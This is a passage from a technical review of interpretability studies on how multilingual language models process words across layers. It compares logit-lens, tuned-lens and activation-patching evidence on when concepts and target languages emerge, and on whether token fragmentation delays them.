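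Closely related languages rarely switched. The highest rates were 12% of 148 sentences from Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% of 151 from Ukrainian to Russian. The patching onset for such pairs therefore rests on few cases, but it is more credible because the lens readings also place it at layer 24.

Qian and Scherrer repeated the patching experiments in two more models, but their published lens readings cover only the first. In all three models, they used the Nynorsk–Swedish and Ukrainian–Russian pairs to find the layer at which a particular target language takes effect.

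| Model | Layers | English takes effect | Content takes effect | Target language takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The content column gives the layer from which the copied vector's source sentence mattered. In Gemma, a vector from an unrelated sentence switched the output to English just as well as one from the matching sentence at layer 16, but at layer 17 the matching sentence's vector began to improve the translation. The order was the same in all three models, although the change was more gradual in Llama. At the answer position, content did not follow the start of English by five to ten layers in any of the models, but the particular target language followed content by seven to ten layers.

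 The gap between English and content was a single layer each time.

### Models trained on more than English

Llama-2, Gemma-2 and Mistral-7B learned mainly from English text. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) compares three 32-layer models with different training. Aya-23-8B learned from a more balanced mixture of languages and supports 23 of them. Llama-3.1-8B learned mainly from English. Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B is a version of Llama-2 with about 20,000 tokens added to its vocabulary and further training on Chinese. The researchers used the lens to follow the answer in 13 languages while the models translated single words, and counted synonyms as correct.

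The models differed clearly when they translated from English into Chinese. In Llama-3.1-8B, English dominated most layers and Chinese appeared only in the final ones, as in Llama-2. In Aya-23-8B, English was still the strongest language between layers 20 and 27, but several others also appeared, including Japanese, which wasn't part of the task. Trinley and colleagues take this as a sign that the model draws on related languages, but acknowledge that some Japanese and Chinese tokens probably overlap, so part of the Japanese signal may be Chinese.

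In Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, Chinese dominated most layers, even though the source word was English. This model is adapted from a Llama-2 of the same depth, so a 32-layer transformer evidently need not shift to the target language late. The adaptation involved training on more Chinese text and adding Chinese tokens to the vocabulary, so the comparison can't show which change moved the shift. An otherwise identical model with the extra training but the old tokenizer would help separate the two effects.

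Trinley and colleagues also tested whether the input or the output language had more influence on the readings. Across 54 translation tasks, they measured the area under each language's probability curve across the layers. Using a language as the output changed its curve significantly for 12 of the 13 languages, while using it as the input did so for only 7. This confirms that lens readings mostly reflect the output language, as expected of a method that reads the next word to be written.

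In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024), Zhong and colleagues studied models with a focus on Japanese, including Swallow (a Llama-2 adapted to Japanese) and LLM-jp (a Japanese model). Later papers summarize the results differently. Trinley and colleagues say these models default to their dominant training language instead of English, while Gurgurov and colleagues say they alternate between English and Japanese depending on the target language. On either account, the latent language in the middle layers depends on the training text and need not be English.

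Single-word tasks may also make the detour through English look more uniform than it is. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) let four larger models continue sentences freely in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For each word in 720 generated sentences, they checked whether its English equivalent appeared in the lens readings. In Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B.

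Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, whereas articles and prepositions rarely did in Llama and Aya. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, *eau* ("water"), *lac* ("lake") and *soleil* ("sun") appeared in English first, but *du* and *le* did not. In a Dutch sentence, *growing* appeared several tokens before the model wrote its Dutch equivalent, *kweken*. The lens can therefore show words the model will write later, not just the next one.

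Words spelled the same in both languages, such as *water* in English and Dutch, make these shares less certain. Schut and colleagues mark them separately because such a reading could belong to either language. The shares also don't give an onset layer. A word counts whether its English equivalent appears early or late, so a model with a share of 41% could switch to the target language as late as one with 71%.

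### What a tuned lens would add

The logit lens assumes that a middle layer represents words in the same way as the last layer. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops this assumption. It gives each layer $j$ its own affine map, meaning a matrix $A_j$ that transforms the vector and a second vector $b_j$ that shifts it, before it applies the output matrix:

$$P_j^{\text{tuned}} = \text{softmax}\left(U\left(A_j h_i^{(j)} + b_j\right)\right)$$

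Training leaves the model itself unchanged. It adjusts only $A_j$ and $b_j$ so as to minimise the divergence between this reading and the model's final prediction $P_L$, averaged over many positions in a text:

$$\min_{A_j,\, b_j} \; D_{\text{KL}}\left(P_L \,\|\, P_j^{\text{tuned}}\right)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

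Suppose a model is about to write the Chinese word for "flower", and the logit lens shows the English word *flower* at layer 20 of 32. If the vector at layer 20 also contains the information that the answer should be in Chinese, the tuned lens's trained affine map can combine the two and show the Chinese word. The onset of the Chinese word would then be at layer 20 with the tuned lens but in the last five layers with the logit lens, even though the computation is the same. The onsets differ because the tuned lens measures how early a simple correction can predict the final answer, while the logit lens measures how early the vector already resembles that answer.

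The first of these questions is more useful for the layer-budget argument, but there is very little multilingual evidence from the tuned lens. Saji and colleagues, like Wendler and colleagues, chose not to use it, because its training could hide the romanized forms they were looking for. The other four studies also report logit-lens readings, and there seems to be no published comparison of tuned-lens onsets across languages.

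The text used to fit the maps could bias such a comparison. If researchers fitted them mostly on English, the correction might work better for English outputs and make outputs in other languages seem to emerge later than they do. Fitting the maps on equal amounts of each language would reduce this problem. Fitting a separate map for each language would avoid it, but each map could then be biased towards its own language regardless of what the vector contains.

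### The readings side by side

The onset layers in the table below are only roughly comparable. Wendler and colleagues and Saji and colleagues track the correct word, while Qian and Scherrer count any token in the right script, which can become likely before the model has settled on a word. This may partly explain why Qian and Scherrer's onset, layer 24, is at 71% of the model's depth, compared with 89% for Chinese in the largest Llama-2 and 95% for native-script Malayalam in Gemma-2 9B. Testing the effect of fragmentation would require the number of tokens per answer word, which is available only for Llama-2. The table omits Schut and colleagues because they report shares without onset layers.

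| Study | Model (layers) | Languages | Tokens per answer word | Latent-language onset | Target-language onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wendler and colleagues | Llama-2-7B (32) | German, French and Russian to Chinese | 1 | English, around the middle | last 5 layers |
| Wendler and colleagues | Llama-2-70B (80) | German, French and Russian to Chinese | 1 | English, layer 41 | layer 71 |
| Wendler and colleagues | Llama-2-7B (32) | translation into Estonian | more than 1 for 98 of 99 words | English, middle layers | final layers |
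| Saji and colleagues | Gemma-2 9B (42) | French to Malayalam and Tamil, native script | not reported | English, middle layers | layer 40 |
| Saji and colleagues | Gemma-2 9B (42) | French to Malayalam and Tamil, romanized | not reported | English, middle layers | layers 38–39 |
| Qian and Scherrer | Gemma-3-4B (34) | English to Nynorsk | not reported | Latin script, layer 16 | layer 24 (distinctive letters) |
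| Qian and Scherrer | Gemma-3-4B (34) | English to Russian and Chinese | not reported | not reported separately | layer 24 (script) |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | Llama-2-13B (40) | "tiger", Malayalam script to Devanagari | several | romanized pieces, from about layer 20 | not reported |
| Trinley and colleagues | Aya-23-8B (32) | English to Chinese | not reported | several languages, layers 20–27 | not reported |
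| Trinley and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B (32) | English to Chinese | not reported | English, most layers | final layers |
| Trinley and colleagues | Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B (32) | English to Chinese | not reported | none before Chinese | Chinese in most layers |

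## Why a late lens reading need not mean a late concept

The layer-budget argument is about words in a model's input, but most lens readings track the word the model is about to output. That output word can appear late even if the model represented the input's meaning early, and at least five explanations for a late appearance don't involve reassembling a word from its tokens.

### Reading a word and writing one

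Suppose a tokenizer keeps *flower* whole and splits its Odia equivalent, ଫୁଲ, into nine bytes. A model has to combine these nine tokens to read ଫୁଲ, but not to write it. When writing, it predicts the first byte in one pass through all its layers, adds that byte to the text, and starts again at the first layer to predict the second. The word takes nine passes instead of one, which makes the output slower, but each pass has the full number of layers. From the second pass on, the model also has to read the bytes it has just written, but comparisons of onset across languages use only the first pass.

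A late onset in the output language could leave more layers for shared processing. If a 32-layer model forms the concept at layer 6 and starts converting it into Odia after layer 28, it has up to 22 layers to work on the concept. If it starts converting after layer 20, it has up to 14. The layer-budget argument is about layers lost at the input end, and a late onset in the output language is not evidence of that loss.

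Slow reading could still affect the lens indirectly. If the model completes the input word late, the answer position receives it late, and everything that depends on it may shift, including the English word that often appears in the middle layers. Four combinations of input and output language show how to tell the two delays apart:

| Input | Output | Answer appears, if reading Odia is slow | Answer appears, if writing Odia is slow |
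|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | early | early |
| Odia | English | late | early |
| English | Odia | early | late |
| Odia | Odia | late | late |

Copying a word or filling a gap in a sentence uses the same language on both sides, as in the last row, so it can't separate the delays. Translation from French into Chinese or Malayalam resembles the third row. The model reads a French word, yet the answer still appears late, which points to writing. (The prompts also contain sample translations in the output language, so the model does read some words in it, but it doesn't have to translate them.)

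Evidence for the layer-budget argument has to come from the second row, where the output stays the same and only the input is split into more tokens. Wendler and colleagues come close to this comparison because they plotted each language pair separately. Llama-2 translated Chinese and Russian words into German, and all the Chinese words were single tokens, while most of the Russian words were not. For both pairs, the lens showed English in the middle layers and German at the end. Without exact onset layers, however, we can't rule out that Russian input delayed both the English and the German words by a layer or two.

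Another way to avoid the problem is to let the model answer with a letter. Qian and Scherrer used multiple-choice questions about passages in languages such as Khmer, Hindi and Ukrainian. The correct option took effect at layer 17 of Gemma-3-4B, well before the model settles on an output language in translation. But they copied vectors from a language in which the model had answered correctly, so layer 17 is not an onset for Khmer.

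### Late conversion into the output language

A model may determine the meaning of its output long before it determines the language and script. The middle layers can process a concept without representing its spelling, so a trained model may compute the spelling only in its last layers. If so, the onset of the lens reading should change with the output script even when the input stays the same. The model should also have components near the end that change the script without changing the meaning.

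Gurgurov and colleagues found such components. They wrote the same prompts in native script and in Latin letters, and ran Llama-3.1-8B on both versions. Then they copied the output of one attention head at a time from the native-script run into the Latin one, at the last position of the prompt, and measured the change in the script margin

$$m = \log \sum_{t \in V_{\text{native}}} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \in V_{\text{Latin}}} e^{z_t}$$

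where $z_t$ is the score of token $t$, and $V_{\text{native}}$ and $V_{\text{Latin}}$ are the tokens that begin with a character of each script. A positive change means that the head pushes the model towards the native script.

For Hindi, five heads stood out, two in layer 30 and one each in layers 20, 24 and 26 of the 32-layer model. When Gurgurov and colleagues replaced the output of these five heads for every token the model wrote, its answers to all 70 new prompts switched from Latin letters to Devanagari. Replacing it only for the first token switched 36% of the answers. Replacing the output of only the top three heads, or of five random heads, switched none. Heads identified using Hindi or Arabic also switched the script in most of five other languages, including Russian and Greek, so the mechanism isn't specific to one alphabet.

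Latin script, which seems to be the model's default, had no similar group of heads. But the model can still produce Devanagari or Arabic script without the five heads. When Gurgurov and colleagues switched off the ten most influential heads, only 20% of the answers to native-script prompts changed to Latin letters.

They also compared the model's average vectors for the same sentences in both scripts and found that these became less similar with depth. That is the direction of change that late conversion predicts. If the model were instead slow to work out what the native-script sentences meant, we would expect the vectors to start far apart and converge late. Similarity of averages is a crude measure, though, since vectors in early layers may resemble each other for reasons unrelated to meaning.

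A change of script can't be the whole explanation, because Nynorsk and Swedish both use Latin letters, but their distinctive letters separated only at layer 24 of Gemma-3-4B. The late layers evidently select the language as well as the script. Saji and colleagues cite a study by Tang and colleagues that found language-specific neurons mainly in the first and last few layers. The neurons in the last layers are consistent with late language selection. Those in the first layers may help with reading, so late conversion and slow reassembly could both occur in the same model.

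### Words without a token of their own

The logit lens can display *flower* because the output matrix has a row for that token, but there is no row for ଫୁଲ, the Odia word for flower. No matter how early the model represents the Odia word, the lens can at best show its first byte, E0, which several Asian scripts share.

The usual remedy is to add up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the word. This can make the word appear too early, since E0 may become likely when the model has determined only the script. If researchers count only tokens that identify the word, it may appear too late or not at all. Latin-script languages have a similar problem. The French *photographier* and the English *photograph* can both begin with *photo*, so Wendler and colleagues excluded such pairs, which is partly why they tested far fewer French words than Chinese ones.

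If this is why words appear late, the onset should depend on how the tokenizer splits the output word. Within one language, words with their own token should appear earlier than words without one. Scoring the whole word instead of its first token should also reduce the differences between languages. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) uses such a score. It supplies the earlier tokens of an answer as input, reads the probability of each next token at layer $j$, and multiplies the results:

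$$P_j(w) = \prod_{k=1}^{T} P_j\left(x_k = w_k \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{k-1}\right)$$

Here $w_1$ to $w_T$ are the tokens of the answer, and each factor also depends on the question. The product solves the problem of shared beginnings but gives lower scores to words with more tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a three-token word scores 0.125 and a nine-token word about 0.002, so a fixed threshold would make the longer word appear later. Taking the $T$-th root of the product would give 0.5 for both, but the comparison would still not be quite fair, because the later tokens of a word are usually easier to predict than the first, and long words have more of them.

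The measurement problem probably distorts readings for Odia and Burmese more than for any other languages considered here. It can't be the main cause of late onsets in general, because single-token Chinese words also appeared only in the last layers of Llama-2.

### What the output matrix favours

Training fits the output matrix $U$ to the vectors of the last layer. Earlier layers may represent the same information in directions that $U$ isn't fitted to. Gurgurov and colleagues limited their lens readings to the last ten layers partly for this reason. They warn that the readings can be poorly calibrated, especially in early layers.

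The matrix may also favour English. Wendler and colleagues interpret the vectors in the middle layers of Llama-2 as representing concepts, which lie closest to English tokens because the model was trained on so much English. Even a small advantage in score can produce a large one in probability, because the softmax function turns differences in score into ratios of probability. If a vector gives *flower* a score 3 points higher than its Chinese equivalent, *flower* becomes $e^3 \approx 20$ times as likely. The lens could then show 80% for English and 4% for Chinese, although the vector may represent nothing specifically English. A change of 3 points in the last layers would make the two words equally likely.

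To see how much of a vector the lens uses at all, Wendler and colleagues calculated what they call its token energy:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean}_{t} \cos^2(h, u_t)}{\text{mean}_{t,t'} \cos^2(u_t, u_{t'})}$$

The numerator measures how closely the vector $h$ aligns with the rows of the output matrix, and the denominator measures how closely those rows align with each other. In the 80-layer Llama-2, $E$ stayed near 20% until layer 70, then rose to about 30% as Chinese replaced English in the readings. So in most layers, the vectors consisted largely of information that had little effect on the immediate prediction. Wendler and colleagues think this information includes details of the input and the choice of target language. The lens would not show a concept in that part of the vector even if later layers were already using it.

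If this explanation is right, a method that doesn't use the output matrix should give a different picture of the same vectors. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) tested this in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, using language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each layer, they fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the vectors from each language's texts as a cloud with a certain centre and shape. The mixture model then gives the probability that a new vector belongs to each cloud. They applied this method and the lens to questions in ten non-English languages.

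Between half and three-quarters of the way through the layers, the logit lens gave English much more weight than the mixture model did. The contrast was strongest in models such as Llama-3.1, where the lens still showed a large share of English while the mixture model already favoured the language of the question. The two methods also often identified different dominant languages. An English reading and the layer at which another language replaces it therefore depend partly on the method.

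The mixture model also bears more directly on how models read, since Bayazit and colleagues fitted it to vectors from texts that the models were reading. In Llama-2 and Aya-23, the probability of the dominant language fell sharply near the start and recovered from the middle layers onwards. Bayazit and colleagues interpret the fall as a mixing of languages. If they are right, languages begin to share some representations long before the lens shows any meaningful word. But this mixing doesn't prove that the model has understood the words. In OLMo-2, a mainly English model, the languages stayed separate through almost all layers. Bayazit and colleagues also stress that nobody knows the true latent language, so their comparison can't show which method is right.

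### Less training text

A model trained on little Odia text has learned less about turning concepts into Odia words. The correct word may therefore gain probability only in the last layers, and the English word may remain a strong alternative until then. The effect of scarce training data is hard to separate from that of fragmentation, because a language with little text usually also gets fewer tokens of its own.

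Holding the tokenizer fixed while varying the amount of training would separate the effect of training from that of fragmentation. Bayazit and colleagues came close by following two models through training, during which a model's tokenizer and depth normally stay the same. In the multilingual model Apertus-8B, the late layers changed sharply between 20% and 40% of the way through training, after which the dominant language in those layers had a probability of about 0.9. More training can therefore change the readings without any change in fragmentation. However, this probability measures how clearly the late layers favour one language, and the layer at which that language first appears could have stayed the same.

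Comparisons between finished models suggest the same conclusion. When Bayazit and colleagues excluded English as a source and target language, Llama-2 still gave English words a high probability in many translations. Aya-23 did so less and Apertus less still, and the probability of target-language words rose relatively early in Apertus. These models were trained on increasingly multilingual text, but they also use different tokenizers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training text.

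Even English can appear late in lens readings. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the lens to three models as they worked on English science questions. The readings turned to English at an earlier layer in Qwen-3 than in Swallow, a model from a family adapted to Japanese, although both ended in English. Tokenizers rarely split English words much, so fragmentation is an unlikely cause of the difference. However, the models differ in many ways, and the paper treats lens readings as suggestive, not as evidence of cause.

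Harrasse and colleagues built a set of models that allow a clearer test. They lowered the share of English in the training text from 90% to 20% across the models and divided the rest equally among four other languages, so Arabic's share rose from 2.5% to 20%. They trained every tokenizer on equal amounts of all five languages. If the onset of Arabic words moved earlier as Arabic's share rose, the training text would be the cause. Researchers could also use these models to test whether more training on a language speeds up reassembly, which would link this explanation back to the layer-budget argument.

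### Several possible first tokens

A model may have formed a concept but still be spreading its probability over several first tokens. In Malayalam, it could translate "flower" as *pushpam* or *poo*, and it could start either word with a longer or a shorter token. Suppose each of these four beginnings has a probability of 0.08. Together they have 0.32, but none reaches 0.1, the threshold that Saji and colleagues used for romanized tokens. If one of them first reaches 0.1 ten layers later, the word seems to appear ten layers later than it would have if the four probabilities had been added together.

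Adding up the alternatives reduces the problem if researchers list them all. Trinley and colleagues added up synonyms in 13 languages, though they also used a threshold of 0.1 to exclude false matches. Wendler and colleagues suspect that missing synonyms contributed to Llama-2's complete failure at filling gaps in Estonian sentences. The Estonian answer there had a slightly higher probability in the middle layers, where English dominated, than at the end. The model seems to have represented some answers at least weakly before failing to produce them.

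If uncertainty causes late onsets, the readings should change with how predictable the next token is, even within one language and script. Consistent with this, romanized pieces were much more common just before the last token of a word than before the first. Saji and colleagues suggest that the model is less certain at the first token than at the last. Bayazit and colleagues found a similar effect between tasks. When the model only had to copy a word, the correct language reached higher and sharper probabilities in the late layers than when the model had to fill a gap in a sentence, where more languages competed. The languages and tokenizers were the same in both tasks, so fragmentation can't explain the difference. Copying also doesn't require the model to retrieve the concept, so uncertainty about the first token may explain only part of the difference.

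### Why the tuned lens does not settle the matter

The tuned lens should help if the output matrix fits the middle layers poorly. But because its correction is trained to match the model's final output, it can show the answer before the model has computed it and hide any intermediate English word.

Bayazit and colleagues found that, on the same questions, the tuned lens moved probability from English to the language of the question. They suggest that the lens may partly replace evidence about the intermediate language with evidence about the final one, as Wendler and colleagues had feared. Bayazit and colleagues report results for broad ranges of layers and don't give an onset for each language.

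The tuned lens can count against a long delay in concept formation more easily than it can confirm one. If a model were translating into Hindi and the tuned lens showed the correct word standing out from other Hindi words at layer 18, the information needed to choose that word must have reached the answer position by then. The comparison with other Hindi words matters because the lens's correction could raise the probability of all Hindi tokens without identifying the right word. A late reading would be much weaker evidence of a delay, since the information might be present earlier in a form that such a simple correction can't extract.

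A correction fitted mostly on English could also make other languages appear late. If Odia makes up 1% of the correction's training text and errors are equally large in every language, doubling the error on Odia raises the average error by only 1%, so training would do little to reduce it. Bayazit and colleagues list the choice of this text among the decisions that may shift their results, though they expect the general pattern to hold.

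Neither lens measures when the model completes a word it is reading. Moving the lens from the answer position to the last fragment of the input doesn't help, because at that position the model is predicting what comes after the word.

### Three telling comparisons

Single-token Chinese words appear late in the lens, so a late reading doesn't require the answer to be split into several tokens. Three of the other explanations remain possible: late conversion, a shortage of Chinese training text, and a bias toward English in the output matrix.

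Saji and colleagues kept the French source word the same when they compared native and romanized script, so the gap of one or two layers must come mostly from producing the output. The comparison doesn't show which part of that process is slower, because romanization changes three things together. It switches to a script that the output matrix may favour, uses a spelling that may be more or less common in the training data, and usually changes the number of tokens. If these effects don't cancel each other out, they add up to only one or two layers out of 42.

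The romanized words still appeared very late, so most of the delay must come from something romanization doesn't change. The cause could be late selection of the output language, or a bias toward English words, since Malayalam has little training text in any script.

Testing fragmented languages that use Latin script removes the script difference from English. In Estonian, where almost no word had its own token, the onset still moved from the final layers in translation to the middle layers in copying. Both tasks used the same language, script and tokenizer, so the number of tokens alone doesn't determine the onset. But Estonian also had very little training text. Hungarian and Vietnamese would make a better pair, because both use Latin script and have plenty of text, while Qwen3 needs about 50% more tokens for Hungarian than for English.

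### The best reply for the layer-budget side

The five explanations mostly concern the second half of the model, so a defender of the argument can accept them all. Reassembling a word from its tokens could still cause a delay that falls entirely within the first half, where the lens showed almost nothing in Llama-2. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model uses these layers partly to integrate a word's tokens.

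This reply is correct about the limits of the lens, but accepting it means that late lens readings no longer count as evidence for the argument. A delay that the lens can't detect has to be shown another way. The experiments with split English words put reassembly at three to eight of the 32 layers in Llama-2-7B, but they don't cover languages such as Odia.

The defender could add that a model that finishes processing the input word late has fewer layers left to convert the result into the target language. In that case, the English word that the lens shows in the middle layers should also appear late. If only the target-language answer appears late, the gap between the two grows, and the cause must lie in the conversion.

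A researcher could easily check this by asking Llama-2 to translate *fleur* into Chinese, once with the normal tokens and once with the word split into letters, and recording the layers at which *flower* and the Chinese word appear at the answer position. The output, its script and its training text would stay the same. If both words appeared three layers later with the split input, slow reassembly would be the likely cause. If neither moved, the model would either have reassembled *fleur* just as quickly or had enough spare layers to make up for the delay.

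The table below applies the same reasoning to each explanation. Each entry gives the expected effect on the answer's onset when one condition changes and the others stay the same.

| Explanation | Input word split into more tokens | Output in another script | Output word gets its own token | More training text | Tuned lens instead of logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow reassembly of the input | later, together with the English word | no change | no change | earlier, if practice speeds up reassembly | still late |
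| Late conversion into the output language | no change | may shift | little change | may shift | earlier |
| No token for the whole word | no change | shifts if the number of tokens changes | earlier or clearer | no change | still unclear |
| Output matrix favours English and Latin script | no change | earlier in Latin script | earlier if the token is frequent | earlier | earlier |
| Less training text | no change | earlier in the more familiar script | little change | earlier | may stay late |
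| Several possible first tokens | no change | shifts if the number of possible beginnings changes | earlier if fewer beginnings remain | earlier if the model becomes more certain | may stay late |

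## When the concept becomes usable: patching and shared features

Unlike the logit lens, activation patching can test how a model represents the word it has just read. A researcher copies the vector at that word into another prompt. If the answer changes to match the word, the vector contained the word's meaning in a form that later layers could use.

### Replacing a word in the middle of a translation

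Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?*, designed such an experiment for Llama-2-7B and later extended it in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. It uses two translation prompts that differ in both the word and the languages:

1. The source prompt gives five German words with their Italian translations, then the German word for "book". The researchers save the vector at the last fragment of this word after each of the 32 layers.
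2. The target prompt gives five French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word for "lemon", which the model has to translate.
3. The researchers run the target prompt, but from layer $j$ onwards they replace the vector at the last fragment of the French word with the saved vector from the same layer. Before layer $j$, the model processes "lemon" as usual.
4. They add up the probabilities of all first tokens that could begin "book" in Chinese, including synonyms, and do the same for "lemon". Then they repeat the run with another value of $j$.

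In symbols, step 3 is

$$h_{\text{lemon}}^{(k)} \leftarrow h_{\text{book}}^{(k)} \quad \text{for } k = j, j+1, \ldots, 31$$

Across 200 pairs of prompts, the model mostly wrote the Chinese word for "book" when the replacement began between layers 0 and 15, and the Chinese word for "lemon" when it began later. The source prompt had asked for Italian, so the vector carried the concept but not the output language.

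This result would also fit a model that translates separately between each pair of languages, in this case from German to Chinese. To test that, Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors of the same concept from five source prompts, with input words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. If each vector is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_{\ell_i}$, the average keeps the concept intact:

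$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{\ell_i}$$

Using the average raised the probability of the correct Chinese word. If the concept were inseparable from its language, mixing five languages should have made translation worse. Averaging over five different German-to-Italian prompts did not raise the probability, so the benefit came from combining languages. The averages also worked in several other models, including the 80-layer Llama-2. *Separating Tongue from Thought* adds that the model could use such an average to write a dictionary definition about as well as when it received the word itself.

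Of the words averaged, the Russian ones matter most to the layer-budget argument, because Llama-2 splits most Russian words into several tokens, while many common Chinese words have one. The vectors at the last tokens of the Russian words were evidently compatible enough with the others for the average to work. However, an average of five vectors can still work when one of them is bad, so the experiment doesn't show that every Russian word had become a usable concept.

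### What the crossover layer means

The answer changes from "book" to "lemon" at about layer 16. This crossover layer marks when later positions have finished reading the word, not when the concept formed.

Step 3 explains this. Suppose the answer position reads the word in layer 16, using the vectors that layer 15 produced. It gets the same "book" vector whether the replacement began at layer 0 or layer 15, so the result is the same whether the model formed the concept "book" at layer 3 or layer 12. If the replacement begins after layer 15, "lemon" has already reached the answer position, and changing the vector at the word no longer affects the answer. Dumas and colleagues confirm that the crossover falls where the answer position stops attending to the word.

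A second experiment supports this. The researchers patched the answer position itself, one layer at a time, with these results:

| Patched layer | Concept in the answer | Language of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" (target prompt) | Chinese (target prompt) |
| 12–16 | "lemon" (target prompt) | Italian (source prompt) |
| 17–31 | "book" (source prompt) | Italian (source prompt) |

So the answer position contains the output language from about layer 12 and the concept from about layer 16. Up to layer 11, it seems to contain nothing about the particular translation, since patching in vectors from those layers did not harm the translation even when the source prompt used the same layout with random words in random languages. This order is not universal. Qian and Scherrer found that content appears before the specific target language in sentence translation, and *Separating Tongue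 from Thought* cites work by Fierro and colleagues that found the concept appears first in factual recall.

The crossover does give an upper limit, since the concept must be usable when the answer position reads it, by about layer 15 for these German words. Llama-2-7B probably completes short English words between layers 2 and 7, so word translation seems to leave at least eight spare layers, minus any the model needs for enrichment. A delay of three or four layers could easily fit within that gap.

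The crossover also depends mainly on the target prompt, because the model reads the concept at that prompt's answer position. Taking the source word from a language whose words split into many tokens should therefore hardly move the crossover. If the source concept were still incomplete when the model read it, the source concept would have a lower probability at every starting layer before the crossover.

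### Native script and Latin letters as input

Saji and colleagues applied the same method to words in two scripts using Gemma-2 9B, whose lens readings showed a gap of one or two layers between native and romanized outputs. In the patching experiment, only the script of the input differed. The source prompts were for Hindi-to-Italian translation, with the Hindi word either in its own script or in Latin letters, and the target prompt was for translating a different word from Malayalam into Italian. In a second version, they averaged source vectors from several Indian languages, again once in native script and once romanized.

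For each starting layer, the researchers recorded the probability of the source concept in Italian. Over 200 samples, the curves for the two scripts were nearly identical, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence below 0.01 in both versions.

A rough calculation shows how small that is. Suppose the divergence treats each curve as a distribution over layers, and each curve is flat up to the crossover and zero afterwards. If one curve covers 24 layers and the other 25, the divergence is $\ln(25/24) \approx 0.04$, four times the limit. A more gradual fall would give a smaller value, so the crossovers are probably within a layer or two of each other. But both source scripts used the same kind of target prompt, so the crossovers should have been close anyway. The similar height of the curves is more informative, because it means the model could use the concept about equally well in either script by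 the time the answer position read the word.

This is evidence against a delay so large that native-script words are still incomplete at that point, but not against a smaller one. If romanized words were ready at layer 5 and native-script words at layer 9, and the answer position read both much later, the curves would be the same.

The comparison also isn't a clean test of fragmentation without the token counts of the two input forms. If Gemma-2 split the native-script words into far more tokens than the romanized ones, as LLaMA's tokenizer did with Khmer, equal curves would mean that the model had made up for heavy fragmentation in time. But Google's later Gemma 3 covers about three Hindi characters with each token, and there is no obvious reason for a romanized word such as *darwaza* ("door") to have its own token. If Gemma-2's tokenizer is similar, the two forms may have had about the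 same number of tokens, or the romanized form may even have had more. If the counts were about the same, the experiment compared two scripts at equal fragmentation.

The forms also differ in familiarity. Hindi text mostly uses its own script, and romanized spelling varies from writer to writer. Slow reassembly in the native script and poor recognition of the Latin spelling could cancel each other out.

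### How shared concepts develop during training

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, repeated the averaging experiment at 26 points in the training of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages. They took 398 nouns from a set translated into many languages by humans, and combined them into 256 pairs of source and target concepts. For a French-to-English target prompt, they averaged source vectors from 42 language pairs that included neither French nor English. They replaced the vectors from layer 10 onwards, and counted an answer as correct only if the whole word matched. Earlier studies had checked only the first token, which can't distinguish *organ* from *organizer*.

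Shared concepts appeared early in training. For most language pairs, patching in the multilingual average was about as accurate as normal translation, or more accurate, from the early checkpoints on, the first of which came after about 48 billion tokens, roughly 1% of the full training. Vectors from a prompt that only copied English words had no large or lasting lead over the multilingual average, so the model doesn't seem to have built separate concepts for each language first and merged them later. The earliest results are weaker evidence, because the model often copied words instead of translating them at that stage, which made normal translation a low standard to match.

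Languages differed more in how well the model could connect them to the shared concepts. In normal translation, accuracy was higher for languages with a larger share of the training text, which was about 6% for French, 2–3% for Russian and about 1% for Estonian. With patching, accuracy depended much less on the input language but still depended on the output language. Patching helped most when the output was English, less when it was Chinese and least when it was Russian.

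Supplying a finished concept at layer 10 removes most of the disadvantage of the weaker input languages, which suggests that the problem arises between the word and its concept. This is consistent with the layer-budget argument but doesn't establish it, because the patch helps equally whether the model would have completed the word too late or never recognized it at all. Estonian also had the least text of these languages, so its disadvantage need not come from fragmentation.

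For the last 10% of training, EuroLLM's developers used more high-quality text and added translations that linked many languages directly instead of mainly through English. Normal translation then improved, especially for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. The model had no more layers than before, and its words were presumably still split into the same number of tokens, which suggests that the improvement came from the change in training text.

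Some of the apparent successes of patching need correcting. Körner and colleagues had native speakers classify the answers in English, Chinese and Russian, and found that patching sometimes changed which answer the model chose without improving its ability to translate:

| Word | Normal translation | With patching | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| French *avocat* | avocado | attorney | choice between two meanings |
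| Spanish *mañana* | morning | tomorrow | choice between two meanings |
| French *tour* | tour | tower | translating instead of copying |

*Avocat* means both "avocado" and "attorney", so the first answer was not a mistake. The patch comes from languages that mostly don't share this ambiguity, and it selects the meaning the test expected. Dumas and colleagues attributed their own gain to removing noise from the concept. Some of the gain may instead have come from removing a second meaning, although they accepted synonyms and chose simple nouns that are easy to picture.

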